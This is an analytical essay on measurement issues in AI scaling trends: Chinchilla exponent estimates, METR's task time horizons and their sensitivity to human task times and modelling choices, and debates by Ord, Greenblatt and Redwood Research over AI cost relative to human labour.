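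Hoffmann and colleagues had instead blamed the way the learning rate falls during training. Neither group found much support for this. Matching the decay to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03 in the larger experiments, and a similar change in the small ones raised it from 0.46 to 0.49.

### Estimates since 2024

Later estimates of the exponent for language models are mostly near 0.5, but they differ even when researchers use the same data. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for their third method, which fits the loss formula directly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) reconstructed part of their data and disputed that interval. According to Pearce and Song, its new constants for the formula imply an exponent of 0.51.

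*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) re-extracted the points from the published figure and found an exponent of about 0.50, with an interval about 0.045 wide. The very narrow interval reappeared when the fit to each random resample started from the final estimate instead of from scratch. Czech and colleagues fitted 217 of the Chinchilla runs and found an exponent of 0.56 to 0.57.

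*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also refits the Chinchilla data and finds a best ratio of about 36 tokens per parameter at every budget. But it fixes α and β at one third in advance, which makes the exponent *a* exactly 0.5. Its result therefore estimates the ratio under that assumption and is not evidence for the exponent.

These differences matter when developers extrapolate. As *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains, the best number of tokens per parameter stays nearly constant if α and β are nearly equal. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, that ratio would fall by about 62 per cent with an exponent of 0.57 and rise by about 74 per cent with an exponent of 0.46.

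Forecasts of loss are uncertain too. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for curves that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as the curve from a standard method. They extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The compute the curves predicted for a given target loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146, depending on the data set. This was partly because the standard method had not found the best fit. But in a synthetic example, the predictions of two curves within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

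## Task time horizon against release date

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) plotted this horizon, on a logarithmic scale, against release date and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

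### How METR calculates a horizon

The original study used 170 tasks. The shortest 66 took people 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the others were software tasks that took one minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems.

METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean time of the people who succeeded. The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no human time. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a pass or a fail.

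For each model separately, Kwa and colleagues fitted the curve

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where t is the task's length and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is the logistic function, a standard sigmoid. The fit chooses h and β. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The steepness β says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With natural logs, a model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 1 would succeed on 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks.

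The last step is an ordinary regression of log h on release date. Its slope gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by redrawing the task families, tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times and repeating the calculation. The horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, which is a 3,300-fold increase, or nearly 12 doublings.

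METR has changed its tasks twice since then. In January 2026 it moved to a suite of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. By May the best models were near the limit of what that suite could measure, and METR warned on its page of current estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR published its next update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing The Information, Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports a horizon of about one human work week for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of 3.6 months.

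### What goes into each axis

The raw measurements behind the vertical axis are the human times, the passes and fails, and the number of tasks in each family, which METR uses to stop large families from dominating. The horizontal axis is the date when a company announced the model. No measurement is on both lists, so the chart has no shared term and its null slope is zero. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put it, the release dates are "used nowhere in the model". (A chart of cost per human hour against task length would be different, because human time enters both axes.)

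The release dates contain little error. The original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were no longer available, so Kwa and colleagues tested later stand-ins and plotted the results at the original models' release dates. If the stand-ins were better than the originals, the early points are too high and the true trend is slightly steeper than the fitted one.

Task time horizon and release date share no variable, but that doesn't explain the trend, because release date is confounded with training compute, training methods and company spending on coding skills. Any series that rises steadily correlates highly with date, so a high correlation means little here. The slope matters more, and errors in the time horizon estimates can change it even without a shared variable.

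### Errors in the shared human times

Every model's horizon depends on the same human completion times. If METR's contractors took twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon would double, and every point on the log chart would move up by the same distance without changing the slope. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any single horizon. They make the same argument about the choice of tasks, because an unusually hard set would lower all horizons together.

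The errors cancel only if they are the same for tasks of every length. Suppose the recorded time is c times the true time to the power g. Substituting this into the success curve gives

log (recorded horizon) = log c + g × log (true horizon)

The constant c moves the line up or down. The exponent g multiplies the line's slope, which divides the doubling time by g. If g is 1.25, a true doubling time of 250 days appears as 200 days.

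A wide range of task lengths limits how much g can differ from 1. In a January 2026 note on the method's limitations, one of the paper's main authors at METR points out that the tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000, and argues that even an error correlated with length wouldn't change the doubling time much. Suppose the records overstate the length of the longest tasks threefold relative to the shortest, and the error grows smoothly in between. Tasks that really span a factor of 10,000 would then appear to span a factor of 30,000, which makes g about 1.12. If the measured doubling time were 207 days, the true one would be 232 days.

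An error in human times distorts the doubling time more over a shorter stretch of the trend. If the same threefold error builds up between tasks of 10 minutes and tasks of 10 hours, g is 1.27, and a measured doubling time of 89 days would really be 113. Claims that progress has sped up since 2024 are based on such a stretch, so they need more accurate human times than the long-run trend does.

### The SWE-bench comparison

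Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems taken from open-source software projects. The horizon again grew exponentially, doubling about every 70 days, compared with every 143 days for models released in 2024 on METR's own tasks.

The human times came from different sources. For SWE-bench Verified, annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. Kwa and colleagues compared some of these estimates with how long their own contractors took, and found that the annotators underestimated the easiest problems the most. This makes weak models' horizons too short and the line too steep.

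For this to explain the whole gap, g would have to be about 2, meaning that if contractors took four times as long on one problem as on another, the annotators would have put the ratio at 16. That is a large distortion, and the two benchmarks also differ in their tasks, so the human times may explain only part of the gap. But the comparison shows that the doubling time can depend heavily on which human times are used.

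On problems from METR's own code, contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as its maintainers. If that ratio is the same for tasks of every length, it changes the measured time horizons but not their doubling time. But suppose contractors take 18 times as long on a maintainer's five-minute task, because they have to read the code first, and only 5 times as long on a four-hour task. Then the two tasks differ in length by a factor of 48 for maintainers and 13 for contractors. A doubling time of 143 days in contractor time would be 96 days in maintainer time, and both figures would be correct.

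### Human times for the longest tasks

Timing people on long tasks is expensive, and many of them fail or give up. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29 per cent of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 have no valid human time, so an expert's estimate is used instead. The missing times are concentrated among the longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR wrote in early 2026 that only about 5 of the 30 longest had been timed.

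METR's January note credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that if the researchers have systematically misjudged the long tasks, they could also be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025. GPT-4's horizon depends mainly on tasks of a few minutes, while a 2026 model's depends mainly on tasks of several hours, so an error in the long tasks would distort a comparison of the two.

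ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the human times matter by carrying their uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

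METR ignores failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, because people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task's length. But if someone gives up after six hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. In the original study, people succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts on the tasks of under a minute and only 51 per cent of attempts on the longer ones, so leaving out failures probably lowers the estimates for long tasks more. ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raised horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Even if the oldest model's horizon rose by 28 per cent and the newest model's by 47 per cent, this would add only a fifth of one doubling to the trend.

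METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that ErnestScribbler could not test for and that might matter more. The times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks, which would make g less than 1 and the measured doubling time too long. Progress would therefore be faster than the chart suggests.

### Which tasks and which models

When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent (METR, 2026). The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's grew by a factor of 2.4 for one version and 3.6 for the other, although the models had not changed and many of the tasks were the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Changing the task suite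 can evidently alter the slope of the trend line as well as its height.

The tasks are also indirectly linked to release date. METR acknowledges in its January note that it mostly builds tasks that current models can't do but might manage in a year or two. It tries to make them equally fair to people and models, but if it chose tasks that suit what models were about to learn, later models would look better as a result. Developers can also train models on tasks that resemble the published ones, and they have had more time to do this for later models.

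Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on both kinds. This is somewhat reassuring, but a program could score even the messy tasks. The November 2026 update included tasks that need judgement, one of which was to design new evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. The trend therefore applies to work that a computer can check.

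METR measures only some models and fits the trend to those at the frontier, so some of the rise could come from plotting only record-holders. METR's intervals have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, or a standard deviation of half a doubling. If twelve equally good models had independent errors of that size, the highest measurement would exceed the average by about 0.8 doublings. The real errors are partly shared between models, which would make the effect smaller. Selection could therefore explain less than one of the nearly 12 doublings.

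Over a few months, however, 0.8 doublings is a lot. A new record 20 per cent above the old one may be due only to luck, and METR's researchers say such differences mean little.

### Modelling choices and the newest models

In March 2026, METR published a note on how its results depend on choices made in the analysis, which matter most for models near the top of the task suite. The leading model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent interval for that horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings.

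The table lists the main alternatives. The last column converts each effect into time, at one doubling every 89 days.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a mistaken penalty on steep curves | up to −20% | 29 days |
| Using another reasonable success curve | up to −35% | 55 days |
| Capping task lengths at eight hours | −10% to −15% | 14 to 21 days |
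| Adjusting for random error in task lengths (Opus 4.6) | −36% | 57 days |
| Using only unpublished tasks (Opus 4.6) | −40% | 66 days |

The penalty was a mistake in METR's code that made every success curve a little too shallow. It raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the trend too steep. METR corrected it on 3 March 2026, after publishing the doubling times of 109 and 89 days.

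Random errors in task length have a similar effect. The note estimates that 80 per cent of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true length, and 80 per cent of the researchers' estimates within a factor of four. Task length is the horizontal axis of the success curve, so these errors flatten the curve through regression dilution. The tasks with the longest recorded times are also disproportionately those whose times are too high, which lengthens the horizons of models that can do them.

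To estimate the size of this effect, the note added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The adjustment made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. But the method is rough. Doubling the error sometimes had no effect on Opus 4.6's horizon and sometimes raised it by 150 per cent.

The drop on unpublished tasks could mean that Opus 4.6 was trained on the published ones, but it could also reflect the model's unusual skill at making programs run better. Nearly all of the drop came from the RE-Bench tasks, which test that skill. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the horizon by only 5 to 10 per cent.

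All five changes in the table lower the newest points. If they affected only those points, the trend would be a little less steep. For example, if twelve evenly spaced models span eight doublings, cutting the last model's horizon by 40 per cent lengthens the doubling time by about 4 per cent. The choice of tasks has a larger effect and is, according to the note, the main source of uncertainty.

### Horizons at 50 and 80 per cent success

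Kwa and colleagues also calculated an 80% time horizon, the task length at which a model's fitted success rate is 80%. These horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with every 207. On its web page, METR gives this similarity as a reason to expect a similar trend at higher levels of reliability.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve. Setting the probability in the formula to 0.8 gives β × (log h − log t) = ln 4, and therefore

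log h₈₀ = log h₅₀ − ln(4)/β

Here h₅₀ is a shared term. If β is the same for every model, the two trend lines are parallel and their doubling times are equal, regardless of the data on how models do at 80 per cent. The doubling times can differ only if β rises or falls with release date. The 80 per cent horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent horizons, which implies that β is between about 1 and 0.8, with no strong trend. The three-day difference in doubling time means the ratio between the two horizons shrank by about a tenth in six years.

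The comparison shows only that the fitted curves have not become much steeper or shallower. It is not a second measurement of the growth rate. It also can't detect the errors that matter most for the slope, because a length error with exponent g multiplies the slopes of both lines by g.

The success curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom separately, and a change at one end moves the other. In a March note, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which can only be an improvement. The fitted curve became steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled the 80% horizon to more than two hours. Likewise, a model that gets better at very hard tasks can get a shorter 80% horizon.

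The 80 per cent horizon would provide independent corroboration only if it had its own data. One could fit a flexible curve that follows the success rates at each task length, or calculate one horizon from half the tasks and the other from the rest. Both methods need more tasks than METR has had. Estimating a 99 per cent horizon would be harder still. It would take about 300 varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1 per cent of them, according to an estimate in the January note.

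### Can accuracy alone reproduce the trend?

Some critics say the time horizon adds little to the percentage of tasks solved. One of them reproduced the rising line using only each model's overall accuracy, the list of task lengths and an assumed β of 0.7.

If the slope β is fixed, the best-fitting horizon h is the one at which the average predicted success rate equals the model's actual success rate (both using METR's weights for task families), so it doesn't matter which tasks the model solved. A model that passed only the long tasks would get the same horizon as one that passed only the short tasks, provided they had the same weighted accuracy. METR lets β vary between models in its published figures, but its March note found that a single β for all models predicted held-out results better.

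A steady gain in accuracy can appear as exponential growth in time horizon. Suppose task lengths were spread evenly on a log scale from one second to 30 hours, a range of 16.7 doublings. If a model solved every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, its horizon would double with every six percentage points of accuracy gained. A steady gain of about 10 points a year would then appear as a doubling time of about 207 days.

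The method does not guarantee an exponential trend, although some people conclude that it does. The conversion determines how many doublings solving an extra task adds to the horizon, but not when a model will solve that task, because the release date enters only one axis. If accuracy had stopped rising in 2022, the horizon would have stopped rising too. The method does assume a log scale for task length, which treats going from one minute to two as the same size step as going from one day to two.

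Nguyen and Fithian tested that idea by estimating how hard each task was for AI from the models' results, letting difficulty increase with human time in whatever shape fitted best. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flat stretch mostly affects models from the GPT-4 period, and Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons for some of them fall outside METR's 95 per cent intervals.

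Nguyen and Fithian's model also gives each AI a unitless ability score. Rescaled to fit on METR's chart, these scores almost coincide with METR's horizons (r² of 0.996), more closely than the model's own horizons do. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that METR may have been measuring ability all along. If so, the steady rise doesn't depend on the details of the conversion into minutes, but the result gives less support to the minutes themselves, which are why people find the chart easy to understand.

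### Exponential or faster

METR fits a straight line on the log scale, which assumes a constant doubling time. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) checks this assumption with a single statistical model that estimates task difficulty, model ability and growth together. On the Time Horizon 1.1 data, constant exponential growth gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. Moss also tried three other growth curves. All four fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts.

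| Shape of growth in log horizon | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Quadratic (accelerating) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

A month here means about 167 working hours. Moss treated the human times as exact, so the reported intervals understate the uncertainty.

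A METR researcher replied that the organization has data going back to GPT-2, and guessed that the straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. When Moss repeated the analysis with the older models included, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, but the trend had a visible kink around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that a single smooth curve did not follow well. METR reports on its web page that exponential growth fits the 2019–2025 data much better than linear growth in the horizon itself or hyperbolic growth. This is consistent with Moss's results, because those two shapes differ much more from an exponential than Moss's do.

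Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so Moss distinguished between the chance of success on a task of average difficulty and the chance of success on a randomly chosen task, which is lower because hard tasks lower the average. For the latest model in the data, the first definition gave a horizon of about 110 minutes and the second about 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes.

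METR's staff agreed that the second definition is the right one, but said their method already comes close to it because the curve is fitted to the results of all the tasks at each length. The statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice METR's. The two models probably disagree because Moss counted errors in the estimated human times as real variation in task difficulty, whereas the statistician treated estimated and timed tasks separately. Moss withdrew the claim that METR had used the first definition but remained unsure what METR's figure measures. The dispute has little effect on the growth rate, since Moss's correction mainly shifts the level.

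The estimated doubling time depends on the period and the tasks more than on the statistical method.

| Source | Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | original tasks, models from 2019 to 2025 | 207 days |
| Kwa and colleagues | original tasks, 2024 models | 143 days |
| METR | original tasks, models since 2024 | 109 days |
| METR | Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days |
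| Moss | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days |
| Faisal | November 2026 update | 110 days |

The newer figures are all well below 207 days, so the recent trend is probably faster than the long-run one. However, these estimates share many of the same tasks and human times, so they are not independent.

If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 40 hours and the doubling time is 3.6 months, a one-month horizon is two doublings away and would arrive around the middle of 2027. That is earlier than the central forecast from any of Moss's curves. The date depends on estimates of how long people would take to do tasks that few have tried. If those estimates are double the true times, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is closer to 20 hours, and a one-month horizon would arrive one doubling, or 3.6 months, later.

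## Cost relative to human labour against task length

METR's time horizons don't include the cost of running the models. An employer choosing between a model and an engineer would also want to know the *cost ratio*, which is the cost of using an AI system for a task divided by what a human would earn for doing it. Plotting this ratio against task length puts human time on both axes, because task length is the time a person needs and the person's pay is that time multiplied by an hourly wage.

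### Why a flat ratio means rising costs

If C is the AI system's cost, T the human time and w the hourly wage, then

cost ratio = C / (w × T)

The chart plots the ratio of AI cost to human cost against task length, which also determines the human cost. On logarithmic axes, if the slope of AI cost against task length is b, the slope of the ratio is b − 1, as long as the wage is the same for tasks of every length. The table assumes a wage of $120 an hour and an AI system that costs $3.60 to run on a one-hour task.

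| How AI cost changes with length | b | Ratio at 6 minutes | Ratio at 1 hour | Ratio at 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 30% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Less than in proportion | 0.5 | 9.5% | 3% | 0.95% |
| In proportion | 1 | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| More than in proportion | 1.5 | 0.95% | 3% | 9.5% |

If AI cost does not depend on task length, the ratio of AI cost to human cost falls with a slope of −1 on log-log axes. If AI cost rises in proportion to length, the ratio is flat. If AI cost grows as length to the power b, and b is 0.5, a ten-hour task costs ten times as much as a six-minute task, but the ratio is one-tenth as large.

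The value to compare the slope with depends on the question. It is 0 for an employer who asks whether long tasks are a worse bargain than short ones, and −1 for someone who asks whether AI systems need more computation for long tasks.

Errors in the human times also pull the slope towards −1, as errors in cost do on a chart of score per dollar. If tasks are spread evenly on a log scale from 90 seconds to 30 hours, errors as large as METR estimates for individual human times account for about a sixth of the variance. A ratio that is constant across task lengths would then have a measured slope of about −0.17 and would appear to halve between six minutes and ten hours. Averaging several people's times for each task reduces the effect.

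### Ord's hourly cost

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), asked whether METR's time-horizon trend depends on ever larger spending. If horizons and costs both tripled each year, the cost of AI relative to human labour would stay constant. If costs grew faster than horizons, the best models would become less cost-competitive with people even as they became able to do longer tasks.

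Ord defines a model's *hourly cost* as the cost of doing a task as long as its 50% time horizon, divided by that length. The length is the time a person would need, so if a task at a model's two-hour horizon costs $10, the hourly cost is $5 even if the model finishes in ten minutes. Dividing the hourly cost by a human hourly wage gives the cost ratio, so both measures include human time in the same way.

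METR's total spending was unsuitable for this comparison because METR runs each model until more computation stops helping, and sometimes far beyond that point. Ord instead used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that plots time horizon against the amount spent on tokens per task, both on logarithmic scales. METR had run each model with a single budget and then calculated the horizon at every smaller amount by counting attempts unfinished at that amount as failures.

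On this chart, a constant hourly cost is a straight line with slope 1. The line for $120 an hour, for example, passes through $120 at one hour and $240 at two hours. Cheaper lines lie further to the left. For each model, Ord drew the line tangent to its curve. They touch at the model's *sweet spot*, where its hourly cost is lowest. Doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon before the sweet spot and less than doubles it afterwards.

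Ord also marked a *saturation point* to show roughly where each curve levels off. The slope there is a tenth of its value at the sweet spot, so spending 10 per cent more lengthens the horizon by only 1 per cent. Ord calls the choice of a tenth somewhat arbitrary.

| System | Where on its curve | Hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 |
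| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | full 1.5-hour horizon | $350 |
| Human engineer | cheapest point | $120 |

The two GPT-5 figures correspond to about $10 and $240 a task, so a horizon 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. Ord found that models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. He considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that unsustainable growth in spending drives part of METR's trend.

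The human curve on the chart is nearly straight. Ord finds this unsurprising, since human performance defines the vertical axis. An eight-hour task costs eight times as much as a one-hour task because the engineer works eight times as long. The line is useful for comparing prices, but it isn't evidence that people handle long tasks better than models do.

The curve for people would probably bend too if METR scored them the way it scores models. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for their contractors, whom they paid for up to eight hours on each task. They thought this figure was artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged contractors to guess or give up early.

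### Could coupling explain Ord's trend?

If every model had cost the same amount to run at its horizon, hourly cost would have fallen with a slope of −1 as horizons grew. Ord found that it rose, so the shared term can't have created the trend by itself. Errors in the horizons can't explain it either. If METR overestimated all of one model's horizons by a factor of two, the model's curve would move up without changing shape, and its sweet spot would stay at the same number of dollars. The model would then appear to have a longer horizon and half the hourly cost, which would partly hide a rising trend.

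Ord reads the horizon and the hourly cost off the same curve, so an error in choosing the point affects both. Because the curve is almost flat at the saturation point, marking the point at ten times the right spending would raise the horizon by only 26 per cent but the hourly cost almost eightfold. The dot would move steeply upwards and slightly to the right, which is the direction of Ord's trend.

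This effect is probably small. The models' horizons differ by about a factor of 15. If they were spread evenly over that range and Ord's saturation points were typically off by a factor of three in cost, a flat hourly cost would appear to rise by about 60 per cent from the shortest horizon to the longest. Errors matter less at sweet spots, because the curve there runs parallel to the lines of constant hourly cost, so a small error changes the horizon and the spending by the same percentage and hardly affects the hourly cost.

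The prices are a bigger problem because METR didn't have final ones for OpenAI's newer reasoning models and based its estimates on o1, an expensive older model. Ord was puzzled by how much these models seemed to cost and suspected they were really several times cheaper. Since o3 and GPT-5 have both long horizons and high hourly costs, correcting their prices could remove much of the trend. Grok 4 already fits the trend poorly, since its hourly cost at the sweet spot is the same as that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much weaker model.

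Some curves also rise at the end, because certain models did not submit their answers until their budgets had nearly run out. These models must have been making progress while their curves looked flat, which makes it hard to tell where their performance levelled off. Ord lists this among the limitations, along with the small number of models and the lack of a fitted trend line. He also suggests plotting hourly cost against release date. That would avoid the coupling, since human time would enter only the vertical axis.

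### Longer tasks or less efficient models

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argued that AI bills can rise for two reasons. Models may be doing longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them, or they may be using more computation relative to what a person would cost to do the same task. Only the second brings AI closer to being too expensive to use.

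Greenblatt illustrated this with made-up curves, first plotting time horizon against dollars and then against cost as a share of human pay. The second chart has human time on both axes. A new model that does tasks twice as long for twice the money moves straight up. If it does tasks twice as long for the same money, it moves up and to the left, and so does a model whose horizon METR has overestimated. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was straight up, with horizons growing while cost stayed at about the same share of human pay.

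On tasks where answers are easy to check, Greenblatt expects models to keep improving for a long time as they use more computation, but with poor returns. For example, eight times the computation might double the horizon. The ratio of model cost to human cost would then rise fourfold each time the horizon doubled.

Ord replied that the early parts of METR's curves are even steeper than Greenblatt assumed, with horizons growing as perhaps the fifth power of spending. At that rate, doubling the spending makes the horizon 32 times as long and cuts the hourly cost by a factor of 16. Greenblatt objected that METR's curves don't show the best each model could do at each budget, because METR cut the attempts off early. An agent that leaves an essential step until late in a run looks useless at small budgets, even if it could have worked faster if told about the limit. Ord accepted this on 12 February.

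The concession makes the sweet-spot figures less reliable. Agents that were told their budgets might reach the same horizons for less money, which would move the curves to the left and lower the hourly costs. If newer models benefited more from this than older ones, Ord's upward trend would be weaker.

Ord still thought spending partly explained METR's trend. A few days later, he wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that he wouldn't be surprised if horizons kept rising partly because of spending.

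### The reply from Redwood Research

A fuller reply, which Ord had commented on in draft, appeared on 27 March 2026 on the blog of Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The reply uses METR's public data on individual attempts instead of the curves Ord used. It estimates the cost of each attempt by multiplying its token count by the model's average price per token, then divides that cost by the human cost of the task.

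The reply calculates each model's median cost ratio on the tasks the model solved that were between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as its time horizon. The ratio was about 3 per cent for current frontier models, with no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours. Widening or narrowing the range of lengths made little difference.

A flat ratio across models means cost has risen in proportion to the horizon. Running a model with a five-hour horizon on a five-hour task costs about 60 times as much as running a model with a five-minute horizon on a five-minute task. Redwood Research accepts that bills are rising and attributes this to longer tasks.

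Coupling could be hiding a real rise in the ratio. If METR's figures overstate the length of the longest tasks threefold relative to the shortest, the true ratio at long horizons would be three times what the chart shows. Taking the median over many tasks doesn't remove an error they all share. But METR's figures could also understate the length of long tasks, because they leave out failed human attempts, and the true ratio would then be falling. The flat trend is therefore uncertain by a factor of a few in either direction, though an error of that size would still leave the ratio well below 1.

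The reply also plots cost ratio against task length within each model, using only successful attempts. The ratios fall as tasks get longer. Coupling also pushes the ratios down, so the fall is weak evidence that AI handles long tasks more efficiently. If the ratio falls by a factor of three while length rises by a factor of 60, the AI's cost still rises by a factor of 20.

The reply attributes the fall to selection. The few long tasks that models solve are probably the cheap ones. Selection can also make the errors in human time worse. A task that takes one hour but is recorded as taking four is easier than most four-hour tasks, so models are more likely to solve it. Looking only at successes therefore favours long tasks whose recorded lengths are too high, which makes their cost ratios too low.

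### Spending caps

In its reply, Redwood Research also tested whether progress would slow if companies limited their spending. It set caps between 1/4 and 1/32 of human pay, and defined the affordable horizon as the longest task that a model has at least a 50 per cent chance of completing within the cap. To calculate this horizon, it fitted one curve to the chance of passing and another to the chance that a passing attempt stayed within the cap, then multiplied the two.

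Since 2024, affordable horizons had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, and the strictest caps barely slowed the trend. The reply describes this as progress at a fixed cost, but each cap is a fixed share of human pay, so the dollar limit rises with task length. At $120 an hour, a cap of 1/32 allows $0.94 for a 15-minute task, $3.75 for a one-hour task and $30 for an eight-hour task. If horizons double every 3.1 months, the dollar limit for a task at the horizon grows about 15-fold in a year.

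Human time therefore affects the result twice. If METR records a one-hour task as taking two hours, the 1/32 cap rises from $3.75 to $7.50. A successful attempt that cost $5 would then fall under the cap, and it would also count as success on a longer task.

The similar doubling times are also not separate evidence from the flat ratio. If the ratio at the horizon has no trend, a cap on the ratio excludes about the same share of successes for old and new models, which shortens all the horizons by a similar factor and leaves the doubling time unchanged. Some models couldn't meet the strictest caps, so the trend under those caps describes only the cheaper models.

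A fixed dollar cap on each task would be a tougher test. On the chart Ord used, such a cap is a vertical line, while a fixed share of human pay is a diagonal one. By Ord's figures, a $10 cap would limit GPT-5 to a horizon of about 45 minutes, compared with two hours at $240. The reply addresses only whether AI remains cheaper than people, not whether horizons have grown more slowly under a fixed dollar cap.

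### Did Ord overstate the costs?

The reply's main criticism is that Ord divides the wrong cost by the horizon. The dollar figure on METR's chart is the spending limit for each task, and most successful attempts cost far less. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, but on METR's chart it needs a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

The gap arises because a time horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of all lengths. Once GPT-5's budget passes $10, most of its additional successes are on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. These successes shift the fitted curve to the right, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Ord's method therefore divides a budget large enough for a four-hour task by a horizon of about 1.6 hours.

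To measure the effect, the reply calculated the spending needed for each model to reach 95 per cent of its full horizon, a simpler version of Ord's saturation point. The resulting hourly costs ranged from $5 to $59, or 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of the tasks that each model solved near its horizon.

The cost and the length describe different tasks, which isn't coupling but could still produce a trend. If the overstatement were 9-fold for the model with the shortest horizon and 64-fold for the one with the longest, a constant hourly cost would seem to rise sevenfold. If the overstatement were unrelated to the horizon, it would only add scatter. The reply argues only that so much noise makes conclusions about the trend unreliable, not that the noise created the trend.

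The reply is right that a spending limit isn't a typical cost, but a company that limited GPT-5 to the median of $1.29 a task would lose half of its successes on tasks of one to two hours. Ord's figure is closer to the budget a company must allow to get the full horizon. Companies that pay only for the tokens they use will usually care more about the median, which is closer to what they end up paying for a typical success.

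### Failures, review and the choice of human

Counting only the cost of successful attempts makes AI look cheaper than it is, because companies also pay for failures. METR (2026) describes the *cost-of-pass*, the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At a model's 50 per cent horizon, where it succeeds half the time, an attempt that costs 3 per cent of human pay has a cost-of-pass of 6 per cent of human pay.

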